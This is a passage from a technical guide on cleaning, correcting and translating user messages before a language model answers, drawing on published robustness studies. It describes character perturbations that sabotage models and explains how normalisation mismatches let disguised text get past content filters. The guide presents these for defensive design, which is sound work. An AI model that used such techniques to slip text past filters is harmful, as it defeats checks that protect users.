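Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. To stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, they wrote a program that inserts one to three variation selectors, chosen at random from all 256, after every character. A student sees the normal question, but with one selector per letter, a model receives "the" as six tokens (three letters and three selectors).

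They tested several models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of selectors after each character. In "thinking" mode, the Qwen models work as reasoning models.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
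| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On 100 programming problems from the Chinese site Luogu, adding one selector per character lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 52.6 and Qwen3-30B's score in thinking mode from 53.2 to 17.2.

Most of the loss came from the selectors themselves, and little of it from the broken-up words. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B clean problems with one token per character, it still scored 91.4%, against 94.1% normally. This qualifies Hu and colleagues' finding that accuracy tends to follow the share of original tokens that survive. Almost none survived here, but every letter was still present and in order. Splitting hurt small models more, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

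Prompting recovered part of the loss. With one selector per character, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0% in non-thinking mode and from 57.5% to 72.8% in thinking mode. Adding one worked example of the cleanup to the prompt raised the non-thinking score to 78.8%. With two selectors per character, the non-thinking score reached only 20.8% even with the example.

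In self-denoising, a language model is asked to restore the clean text before a model acts on it. With the worked example, 12.4% of the responses contained a faulty restoration, and only 40% of those ended in the right answer. A short program that deletes variation selectors would restore these English problems exactly, so the model's accuracy should return to about 94%, though Zhuo and colleagues didn't test such a program.

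The fixed rule works only because variation selectors serve no purpose in an English mathematics problem. Inserting the letter "A" after every character instead cut accuracy to 3.2%, partly because the tokeniser merged the extra letters with their neighbours. A rule that deleted every "A" would also remove the ones that belong in the question.

Nobody adds variation selectors to every character by accident. A pasted paragraph might contain a few soft hyphens, which probably do far less harm. Accuracy in the experiment also depended on how varied the selectors were. With three insertions per character, it was 67.1% when a single selector was repeated and about 2% when selectors were drawn from all 256. Length is more of a concern for real messages. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B's non-thinking score with one selector per character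 fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the same introduction hardly affected its score on clean text.

### Look-alike letters

The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different code points, and neither NFC nor NFKC merges them. People mix up such letters by accident. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives the example of a programmer who wants to type "HTTPОтвет" (Russian for "HTTP response") but forgets to switch keyboards, then deletes the visibly wrong letters and leaves a Latin "O" in place of the Cyrillic one.

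The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of look-alike characters for detecting strings that are easy to confuse. A program splits composed characters, removes invisible ones and replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alike group, producing a "skeleton". Two strings with the same skeleton are easy to confuse. For example, "Paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as the all-Latin spelling.

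Skeletons are for comparison only. The table replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase "l", so a layer that sent skeletons to the model would damage "15mg". The order of steps can also matter, because the table and NFKC sometimes choose different replacements, as the developer paultendo shows in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. They may differ on characters like the old long "ſ", which looks like an "f" but which NFKC turns into an "s".

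The safe default is to flag look-alike letters without changing them. A reasonable exception is a word that is Latin apart from one Cyrillic letter, if replacing that letter gives a word in the application's dictionary, such as "warfarin". A layer shouldn't replace every letter that resembles one in another alphabet. The Unicode Consortium cautions that a simple test flags large numbers of legitimate words, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike.

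Some guides still recommend the Consortium's older report on these problems, *Unicode Security Considerations*. The Consortium says in a notice headed *Stabilized Technical Report* that it stopped maintaining the report in 2014 and that some of the advice may now be misleading.

### Spacing and capitals

Stray spaces changed medical advice in experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues, so they are worth tidying. A layer can safely reduce repeated spaces within a sentence to one and trim spaces from the ends of the message. It should keep line breaks, because they separate the items in a list or the lines of an address.

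Columns are an exception. Here is an invented table of INR results, a blood test for people who take warfarin:

```
       Mon    Tue    Wed
INR    2.1           3.4
```

If the layer reduces every run of spaces to one, the second line becomes "INR 2.1 3.4", and Wednesday's result appears to be Tuesday's. When neighbouring lines contain wide gaps or tabs, the layer should leave all of that spacing unchanged.

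By default, the layer leaves capitals unchanged. Converting everything to lower case turns "US" into "us" and introduces another fault that changed the medical advice. Restoring missing capitals takes more judgement than a fixed rule can provide. If the layer has to look up a drug name, it can use a lower-case copy for the search and still send the model the user's capitals.

### Program code and character positions

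Almost every step in this section can break program code. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together. Reducing each run of spaces to one would give lines indented by four and eight spaces the same indentation, which changes the program or stops it from running. In C, two slashes start a comment that lasts until the end of the line, so replacing the line break with a space can make the next instruction part of the comment. Most languages also treat `total` and `Total` as different names, so lowercasing the code can make two names identical.

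Clean-up can remove the fault the user is asking about. The Unicode Consortium describes a C program that should fill a whole table with zeros but fills only the diagonal, because one loop uses a Cyrillic "і" as its variable. If a user pastes this program and asks what's wrong, a layer that replaces the Cyrillic letter sends the model a corrected program, and the model may answer that the code is fine.

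NFC isn't always safe for code either. In another of the Consortium's examples, a program has two counters whose French names look identical, but one is written with a composed "é" and the other with a separate accent. If the programming language treats them as different variables, the program counts correctly. After NFC they have the same name, and the program reports a total of zero. The Consortium also advises programming languages never to silently normalise text inside quotation marks.

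The best default is to make code a protected span, a part of the message that a step may not alter. The layer decodes the code and flags any suspicious characters, but otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is easy when the interface has a separate box for code. When users paste code into an ordinary message, the layer should leave anything that looks like code untouched, because leaving a few extra spaces in prose does less harm than breaking a program.

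Clean-up also changes the positions of characters. If the accent in "café: 5mg" is stored separately, the "5" is the eighth code point, but NFC merges the accent with the "e", making the "5" the seventh. If a checker finds a dangerous dose in the processed message and the interface highlights the same positions in the raw one, the highlight will start one code point too early, plus one more for each soft hyphen removed before the dose. To prevent this, the layer should record where each processed character came from in the raw message. If nothing in the application uses positions, storing the raw message is enough.

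### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Many applications use a content filter to block some messages or send them to a person. The filter must run after normalisation, on the same string that the model will receive. *Unicode issues*, a guide for programmers, records that in 2007 people used full-width characters to get past security checks. NFKC normalisation turns the full-width slash into an ordinary "/", so a check for "/" that runs before normalisation misses it, and the program then receives an ordinary slash.

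The same mistake can harm an honest user. Suppose a clinic's filter sends any message containing "overdose" to a nurse, and a parent pastes a sentence from a website where that word contains a soft hyphen. If the filter checks the raw message, it finds no match. The layer then removes the hyphen, and the model answers a question that should have gone to the nurse.

The opposite problem occurs when the filter checks a cleaned copy but the model receives the raw message, including characters the filter never checked. People can exploit either problem with deliberately disguised text.

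A filter may make extra copies for comparison, such as a skeleton or a lower-case version, provided it also checks the exact string that goes to the model. If a later step corrects the message's spelling, translates it or joins it to other text, the filter has to run again on the result. As the Unicode Consortium points out, joining two normalised strings doesn't always give a normalised one. An accent at the start of a message can combine with the last letter of the text before it, so the application should normalise again at the join before it runs the filter.

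## Correcting spelling and informal wording

Fixing "warfrin" takes a spelling corrector, which has to work out which word the user meant, and sometimes it will pick the wrong one.

Correcting the spelling in a prompt can both help and harm the result. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to CodeLlama-7b, a small code-writing model, for a function called `modp` that returns 2ⁿ modulo p (the remainder after dividing 2ⁿ by p). The model wrote it correctly. When "modulo" was misspelled as "mmodulo" and "numerics" as "numerixs", its code multiplied *n* by 2 instead of raising 2 to the power *n*. A spelling corrector could fix both words, but it could also change `modp`, which isn't an English word, to "mode". A program that tests the function by name would then fail to find it.

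### The noisy-channel corrector

The classic spelling corrector treats typing as a noisy channel. The user has a word *w* in mind, the channel sometimes damages it, and the corrector receives only the typed string *s*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user meant *w* is:

P(*w* given *s*) = P(*w*) × P(*s* given *w*) ÷ P(*s*)

P(*s*) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector chooses the word *w* that maximises P(*w*) × P(*s* given *w*). P(*w*) is how common the word is, and P(*s* given *w*) is how likely someone who meant that word is to type *s*.

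Suppose a user types "tabels". The table compares three candidate corrections, using invented numbers. The slip column shows how many times people type "tabels" per 100,000 attempts at each candidate, and the frequencies are per million words.

| Word | Slip needed | Chance of slip | Frequency in general text | Product | Frequency in pharmacy messages | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tables | swap "l" and "e" | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 5 | 500 |
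| labels | "t" for "l" | 1 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| tablets | swap "l" and "e", drop a "t" | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

In general text, "tables" accounts for 4,000 of the total of 4,040, a probability of 99%. In pharmacy messages, "tablets" accounts for 10,000 of 10,550, or 95%, even though it requires two slips. A corrector that used word frequencies from the web would choose "tables" with high confidence in a pharmacy message and send the model the wrong question. A developer should therefore estimate word frequencies from the application's own messages.

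The rule also explains why such correctors damage names. If a word isn't in the corrector's list, its P(*w*) is zero, so the corrector replaces it with a listed word that is close enough, even if the user typed it correctly. The developer can instead give unlisted strings a small probability. If that probability is too low, the corrector still changes correct names, and if it's too high, the corrector leaves typos alone.

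This simple version looks at one word at a time, so it misses "weak" typed for "week". A better version replaces P(*w*) with the probability of the word given its neighbours. In "take 2 tabels", the first two words make "tablets" much more likely. But to catch errors like "weak", the corrector has to consider changing correctly spelled words too, which gives it many more chances to introduce errors.

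Informal spellings need separate treatment. "Tmrw" is four deletions away from "tomorrow", so a model built for single typing errors assigns almost no probability to that match. A short list of common abbreviations handles these spellings more reliably.

### Trained neural correctors

A neural corrector learns from pairs of sentences, one with errors and one without. Some neural correctors label each token with either itself or its correction. Others write a new sentence, so they can also add or drop words. Neural correctors predate today's chat assistants. In 2019, for example, Pruthi and colleagues placed a trained word recogniser in front of a text classifier to defend it against deliberate misspellings.

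Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, compared both designs in nine languages. They scored the corrections with F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the corrector's changes that are right) and recall (the share of errors that it fixes):

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

F0.5 suits a preprocessing layer better than the more common F1 score because it gives precision more weight than recall. A missed typo leaves a word the model may still interpret correctly, while a wrong correction gives the model the wrong word. A corrector with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F0.5 score of 82%, compared with 64% for one with 60% precision and 90% recall. Both have an F1 score of 72%, because F1 weights precision and recall equally.

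After training on 5,000 French sentences, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 87.2, against 47.0 for JamSpell, an older type of corrector. In Bulgarian, the gap was much smaller, at 48.7 against 42.0. In Sinhala, which about 20 million people in Sri Lanka speak, Gemma scored 62.3 with 5,000 training sentences and 82.9 with about 510,000. Without any training for the task, Gemma scored 4.1 in Sinhala and Llama 3.1 scored 38.6. Using a general model to correct text in a language it handles poorly is therefore risky, and developers should test each language separately.

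A good score on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The Gemma model that reached 82.9 in Sinhala scored 58.3 on newspaper text, 33.6 on government documents and 31.7 on social media. Gunathilake and colleagues suggest that informal writing and mixed languages make social media hard. Government documents were almost as hard, so that can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar subject matter probably contributed too.

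They also tested whether correction helps a later task, classifying the sentiment of Sinhala text. In their results table, F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.92 when they corrected only the classifier's training text, and to 0.93 when they corrected the test text as well. In the text of the paper, however, they attribute the 14-point gain to correcting the test text. A preprocessing layer corrects only incoming text, so the relevant gain is the one point from correcting the test text.

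### Self-denoising

Self-denoising needs only a general language model and a prompt asking for the clean text, with no extra training, so it is the easiest of the three kinds of corrector to add to an application.

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 Large, on three classification tasks: deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. Each task had six instructions, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text". The researchers corrupted the instructions but left the sentences, passages and reviews unchanged.

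A program altered the wording in two ways. Character edits produced "Evaluane the sentiment" and "clahsify", while word swaps produced "Estimating the emotion". In both cases, the program searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most, so the damage was worse than typical accidental errors. It left the answer labels, such as "positive", intact.

The table gives the performance drop rate for each kind of damage, and the average reduction in that rate compared with no repair.

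| Method | Character edits | Word swaps | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote over five restored versions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training the model to tolerate damaged instructions | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
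| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |

One pass of self-denoising removed about four fifths of the loss from character edits but only a quarter of the loss from word swaps. The noisy-channel rule helps to explain the difference. "Clahsify" is clearly an error, and "classify" is the only common word likely to be mistyped that way. "Emotion" is a correct word in a phrase that makes sense, so there is no sign that it was changed, and several other words could have been there originally. Some swaps also followed the wrong meaning of a word. In one example in the denoising prompt, "sentences" has become "condemns", as if the instruction were about prison sentences, and the letters of "condemns" give no clue to the original. Agrawal and colleagues also measured how far the instructions moved from their original meaning, and word swaps moved them further than character edits did.

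Repeating the process improved the results little and took up to five times as many calls to the model. Compared with the plain prompt, fine-tuning (further training) on about 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts repaired word swaps much better but character edits less well. The training pairs included damage from the same two programs used in the test, so the 59.2% may not carry over to other kinds of noise.

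Perplexity smoothing made results worse. It hides up to ten important words, uses a small language model to suggest replacements, and keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, meaning the wording most predictable to a language model. The suggestions depend only on the surrounding words, not on the letters in the hidden word. In noisy-channel terms, the method uses something like P(*w*) and leaves out P(*s* given *w*), which probably explains the failure. A corrector that makes text more typical without staying close to what the user typed will tend to replace unusual facts with common ones.

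The experiment's main limitation is that it damaged the developer's instruction, not a user's message. A model can easily restore the stock wording of a classification instruction, but a user's "2 of the 5mg" could just as well be "3 of the 5mg". A developer can also check a restored instruction once and reuse it thousands of times, whereas a preprocessing layer receives a new message each time and nobody checks its output.

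On undamaged instructions, accuracy was 80.0% with self-denoising and 80.1% without it. This doesn't establish that self-denoising is harmless, because the result covers only 18 different instructions, none of which contains a person's name, a dose or a product code.

### Self-denoising in front of code models

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, tested something closer to a preprocessing layer. They took three sets of programming problems, written mostly in English, and added keyboard typos, replaced words with near-synonyms, or had a language model paraphrase the whole problem. Three code models then answered the noisy problems with and without repeated self-denoising. Averaging their results over the three sets of problems gives these changes, in percentage points:

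| Noise | 1.3B model | 6.7B model | 32B model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | +0.9 | +2.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Near-synonyms | +0.8 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Paraphrase | +0.7 | +0.3 | −3.3 | −0.8 |

The 27 individual comparisons ranged from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 4.3. Scores rose in 15, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 3, and the average change was almost exactly zero. The sets contained between 164 and 500 problems, so some of the smaller changes reflect only one or two problems. The pattern still fits what Agrawal and colleagues found, since self-denoising helped most with typos. A paraphrase contains no errors to fix, so any change the denoiser makes to it may help or hurt.

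Scores on paraphrased problems fell by an average of 12.6 points even when the denoiser was a much larger model, a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters. In the worst case, the smallest code model's score fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. Yang and colleagues don't explain this drop, but a score so close to zero suggests that the rewritten problems had lost something nearly every test depends on, such as the name of the function.

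Yang and colleagues also report an ablation, in which they removed denoising from their method to measure what it contributes. The method uses denoising only during training. The model restores a noisy problem and writes 64 programs for the restored version. The method then takes the most common program structure as the target and trains the model to produce similar programs from the raw, noisy problem. Without denoising, the 1.3B model scored an average of 2.5 points lower with typos, 3.1 with near-synonyms and 2.1 with paraphrases. This is evidence that denoising produces better training targets. The trained model answers raw messages, so the ablation doesn't support putting a denoiser in front of it.

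One training method discards a restored text if its length differs from the original's by more than half. On one set of problems containing typos, this check rejected 74% of a 1.3B model's restorations. Correcting typos should hardly change a text's length, so a model this small is unsuitable as a denoiser.

### Over-correction and protected spans

Over-correction means changing text that was already right. With drug names, this can produce the name of a different real drug. A corrector may well change "quinidine" (a drug for irregular heartbeat) to "quinine" (a drug for malaria) if its word list includes quinine but not quinidine.

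Product codes are even harder to correct. Most strings of letters aren't words, so a mistyped word usually resembles only a few real ones. But XR-205 and XR-206 may both be products, and if a user types one instead of the other, a corrector can't detect the mistake from the code alone.

A few wrong corrections can cancel out the benefit of many right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 messages contain 100 words that aren't in the dictionary, of which 80 are typos and 20 are correctly spelled names. If the model already handles 76 of the typos correctly, correcting all 80 can improve at most four answers. If the corrector also changes five of the names, it may spoil five answers.

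Protected spans reduce this risk. A practical procedure is:

1. Mark the parts of the message that the corrector may not change. These include numbers and their units, strings that mix letters and digits, code, quotations, web addresses and words such as "not". Add names that the application already knows, such as the user's own name, their prescriptions and the product catalogue.
2. Run the corrector on the rest.
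3. Check with a program that every protected span is still there, unchanged and in the same order. If any is missing, send the raw message.

Both research groups put part of this into the denoising prompt. Agrawal and colleagues list words that the model must not modify, and Yang and colleagues forbid changes to code, names, versions and numbers. A model might not follow these instructions, so the program in the third step still has to check the result. A length check is not enough, because deleting ", NOT the 3mg" shortens the warfarin message from 65 characters to 52, a change of 20%, well within the limit of half.

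Protecting names in code and numbers from correction also preserves any mistakes in them. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, typos changed the variable `nums` to "gumd" in places and garbled the function's name. A denoiser that follows their prompt would leave both as they are. If a user types 50mg instead of 5mg, the layer will pass on 50mg. This is still better than changing it, because the assistant can ask the user about an unusual dose, whereas a layer that silently replaced unusual doses would sometimes overwrite a correct one.

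A misspelled drug name isn't on any list of protected names. One cautious rule is to correct it only when exactly one known drug is a single edit away, and to give the model both forms, for example "warfarin (typed as warfrin)". The model can then ignore the correction if it doesn't fit the rest of the message.

### Dialect and slang

Sperduti and Moreo argue that there is often no correct form to restore, although correction assumes there is one. They note that sociolinguists, who study language in its social setting, treat many unusual spellings as variations that people use to express a group identity, represent a dialect or avoid censorship. Normalising these spellings can remove information that a later task needs. A translator of fiction, for example, may want to replace a character's dialect with a similar one in the other language. Sperduti and Moreo also argue that correcting misspellings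 first takes away a chance to learn how people read them so easily, but this reason to avoid correction matters more to researchers than to someone running a pharmacy assistant.

A corrector can accept both "labor" and "labour", and standardising spellings that reflect an accent rarely changes medical advice. Dialect grammar can matter a great deal, though. In Irish English, "I'm after taking my tablet" means that the speaker has just taken it. A word-by-word corrector leaves the sentence unchanged because every word is in the dictionary. A language model rewriting it in standard English might produce "I want to take my tablet", which wrongly suggests that the patient has not yet had the dose.

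Slang is a similar problem, and there is evidence that language models handle it better than word lists do. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets. Many slang words for opioids also have ordinary meanings. "Smack" can mean heroin, but only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing the word were about opioids. Labelling every tweet containing the word as opioid-related gave an F1 score of 0.009, while the four models scored between 0.54 and 0.86.

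A second test used 4,062 tweets that the researchers hadn't selected by keyword. The models found between 69% and 97% of the tweets about opioids, and six published word lists found between 5% and 39%, though most of the lists raised fewer false alarms. Only one list included "norcos", from the brand name of an opioid painkiller, but all four models recognised it. The recall figures for the models are probably somewhat too high. People labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged as related or uncertain but only a sample of the rest, so they would have missed many of the opioid tweets that GPT-4 missed.

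Carpenter and colleagues also imitated new slang by replacing the drug words in 80 opioid tweets with the names of Pokémon, creatures from a video game. The models recognised an average of 59% of these tweets from the context, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Searching with one official word list found 10% of them. Pokémon names already have a meaning, so the figures for truly new words could differ.

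The study tested classification without a corrector, but it suggests that it's safer for a corrector to leave unfamiliar slang as it is and expand only abbreviations with one likely meaning, such as "tmrw". The meaning of slang depends on the surrounding words, which the main model receives anyway. A corrector working from a dictionary could turn "norcos" into "narcos", which is one letter away, and the main model would then have no sign that the user had taken an opioid.

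### Correcting the warfarin message

The table shows two correctors applied to the message by hand. The first replaces unknown words with dictionary words up to two edits away, a limit that Gunathilake and colleagues also used for one of their older correctors. The second adds protected spans and lists of drug names and abbreviations.

| Raw text | Dictionary corrector | Corrector with lists and protected spans |
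|---|---|---|
| tonites | "tones", "tonics" or "ignites" | tonight's |
| warfrin | "warfarin", or possibly "warring" if the dictionary has no drug names | warfarin (typed as warfrin) |
| tmrw | "term" or "torn" | tomorrow |
| 2, 5mg, NOT, 3mg | probably unchanged, but without a check | unchanged, with a check |

The dictionary corrector can't change "tonites" to "tonight's", because the two are three edits apart. If it substitutes "tonics" instead, the processed message begins "missed tonics warfarin". This is worse than the raw message because it omits the time of the missed dose and adds a product the user never mentioned.

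The second corrector produces "missed tonight's warfarin (typed as warfrin), can i take 2 of the 5mg tomorrow, NOT the 3mg". It keeps all the facts and doesn't fix the lowercase "i" or the missing question mark, because fixing them wouldn't help anyone answer. But a strong model would probably have understood the raw message just as well. If a paired test confirms that, the corrector has no benefit for this message.

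## Translating messages before the model answers

Suppose the pharmacy assistant also receives this invented message in Spanish:

> anoche se me olvidó el Sintrom, ¿puedo tomar mañana 2 de las de 1 mg, NO las de 4 mg?

A user who forgot last night's Sintrom asks whether they can take two of the 1 mg tablets tomorrow, "NOT the 4 mg ones". Sintrom is a brand of acenocoumarol, a drug related to warfarin that many patients in Spain take. If the builders tested the assistant only in English, the message has to be translated into English to fall within the range of inputs they tested. But if the translator replaces "Sintrom" with "warfarin", the model will answer about a different drug.

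### What each choice translates

A developer has four main choices. Direct inference gives the model the message in the user's language. Pre-translation translates the whole prompt, usually into English, before the model answers. Selective pre-translation translates only parts of it. In self-translation, the model translates the prompt itself before answering.

The prompt for the Sintrom question might contain an instruction, a passage from the Spanish patient leaflet, a few sample questions with answers, and the user's message. The table shows the language of each part.

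| Part of the prompt | Direct inference | Pre-translation | One selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ("answer only from the leaflet") | Spanish | English | English |
| Context (the leaflet passage) | Spanish | English | Spanish |
| Examples (sample questions and answers) | Spanish | English | Spanish |
| Question (the user's message) | Spanish | English | Spanish |
| Answer | Spanish | English, then translated into Spanish | Spanish |

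Full self-translation produces the same prompt as pre-translation. The selective version in the table is the way to use English that requires the least work, because the developer writes the instruction once and the user's words are left untranslated.

Pre-translation needs a return translation, unless the answer is only a number or an option letter. An error in either translation or in the model's answer can reach the user. Suppose the translator preserves the meaning of 95% of messages, the model answers 90% of English questions correctly, and the return translation preserves the meaning of 95% of answers. If the errors are independent, about 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 81% of users get a correct answer. With these invented figures, direct inference is better in any language where the model answers more than 81% of questions correctly.

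### From English-first models to multilingual ones

Early language models learned mostly from English text, and translating messages into English first usually helped them. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, tested self-translation on seven models with up to 30 billion parameters. They showed each model four sample translations, had it translate the test questions into English, and then gave it the English versions to answer. The average score of the largest model, a version of Meta's LLaMA, rose from 43.1% to 46.6% over five tasks. Because the model did its own translating, it must have had abilities it couldn't fully use in other languages. A dedicated translation system raised scores further, though its advantage shrank as the models got larger.

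Etxaniz and colleagues also point out a weakness in their tests that affects much of the later research. The non-English questions were translations of existing ones, mostly from English. Translating such a question back into English partly restores the original, which is probably easier than translating what a Swahili speaker would write unprompted. These tests may therefore make translation look more useful than it would be for real messages.

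A year later, a more multilingual model produced very different results. *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) compared direct inference with pre-translation by Google Translate on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, across six tasks and 108 languages. With the larger model, direct inference was better in 94 languages. It scored 88.4% on a reading test, against 84.3% with pre-translation. Pre-translation was consistently better in seven languages: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. All seven are low-resource, meaning there is relatively little text to train on, but direct inference was better in more than 85% of the study's 60 low-resource languages.

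In some tests, the correct answer is a phrase copied from the passage, so an answer that has been translated through English may be correct and still not match it. To score pre-translation fairly, the researchers removed questions whose reference answer didn't survive translation into English and back, and they also scored all the results in English. Direct inference still did better for the larger model. It also did better on TyDiQA, whose questions came from speakers of each language, so the result doesn't depend only on translated questions.

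Intrator and colleagues also counted the languages in which each method did better, because a few languages can skew an average. On one question-answering test, the smaller model scored higher on average with direct inference, but only because its scores rose by 30% in Chinese and 23% in Thai. In most of the other languages, its scores fell slightly.

### Translating only part of the prompt

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested whether prompts that mix languages work better than prompts entirely in the original language or entirely in English. They divided each prompt into an instruction, a context, examples and an output, and either left each part in the original language or translated it into English, which gives 16 versions with examples and 8 without. They tested 35 languages on four tasks: answering questions from a passage, finding the names of people,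 places and organisations, summarising news, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral and BLOOMZ, all of which are now old.

With GPT-3.5, the best version beat full pre-translation in 92% of the languages and beat direct inference in 90%. The table shows some of its scores and its relative gains over the two simpler methods.

| Task | Language | Best score | Gain over direct inference | Gain over pre-translation |
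|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | German | 0.85 | 18% | 9% |
| Questions on a passage | Telugu | 0.53 | 210% | 253% |
| Finding names | Hausa | 0.70 | 62% | 51% |
| Summarising | French | 35.1 | 16% | 10% |
| Comparing sentences | Swahili | 0.73 | 58% | 28% |

These gains are probably too high. The researchers scored every version on the same 250 or so questions and then picked the best one for each language. With 24 versions to choose from, the top score will often be partly luck. Some pre-translation scores also look strange. The reported gains imply about 0.17 for Russian passages but 0.68 for Greek ones, although Google Translate handles both well. The measure counts words shared with the reference answer, so a correct answer loses points if translating it back from English changes the wording.

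The results are more useful for deciding which parts to translate. When the answer had to come from the text, as in answering questions about a passage or finding names, the models usually did better if the context stayed in the original language, especially for low-resource languages. The language of the context made little difference to summaries and sentence comparisons. For summaries in low-resource languages, GPT-3.5 did better if it wrote in English and a translator converted the result. BLOOMZ, which was designed for many languages, did better with prompts in a single language.

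Mondshine and colleagues think selective pre-translation works partly because it limits the damage from a poor translator. The correlation between translation quality and scores was 0.23 when they translated the whole prompt, but only 0.05 with the best selective version.

A selective prompt can also produce an answer in the wrong language. GPT-3.5 used the requested language for 96% of summaries but only 56% of answers about passages. Newer models probably use the requested language more often, and a program can easily check the language of each answer before the user receives it.

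Translating only the user's question can make the result worse. Mitra and Agrawal (2026) found in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* that an English question about a passage in another language weakened the link between the question and its evidence. If the Sintrom leaflet stays in Spanish, the question probably should too.

### Which languages still need translation

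The leading models now have little left to gain from translation on some tasks. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used test questions that professionals had translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The high-resource group was Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, and the low-resource group included Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Ilocano. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems that each model solved.

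| Model | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.4 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

A perfect translation would give the model the English question, so the model's English score is a sensible upper estimate of what translation can achieve. By that estimate, the most translation could add for the three commercial models at the top is 2.8 to 3.6 points in the low-resource languages and 0.4 to 2.3 points on science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it could add up to 57 points in mathematics.

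Han and colleagues had required the models to reason in the language of the question. The models generally did better when instructed in English to reason in English, so developers may be able to close part of the gap without translating the message.

Translating the answer back into the user's language is harder for low-resource languages. On an automatic measure of errors in translation from English, where lower is better, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 2.4 for high-resource languages and 3.5 for low-resource ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 5.9 and 14.8.

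An individual language can differ a lot from its group's average. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, tested ten languages on a version of the MMLU exam. These are the percentages for DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model that newer ones have since replaced:

| Language | Direct inference | Pre-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 | +0.4 |
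| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | +0.9 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | +1.3 |
| Indonesian | 85.3 | 86.0 | +0.7 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | +3.1 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | +7.5 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | +22.6 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | +48.7 |

The Korean result is suspicious. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had too little Korean training text, but Korean has far more text online than Sinhala, in which the model scored 72.0%. A fault in the Korean prompt or in how the program read the answers seems more likely. Without Korean, the average gain from translation falls from 9.2 points to 4.9.

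For the other languages, translation helped most where the model was weakest. It can help even when the translation is poor. On the 10% of questions with the worst translations, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 67.3% with the translation and 53.2% with the original. Because the model handles Yoruba poorly, even a clumsy English translation of a Yoruba question is more useful to it than the original.

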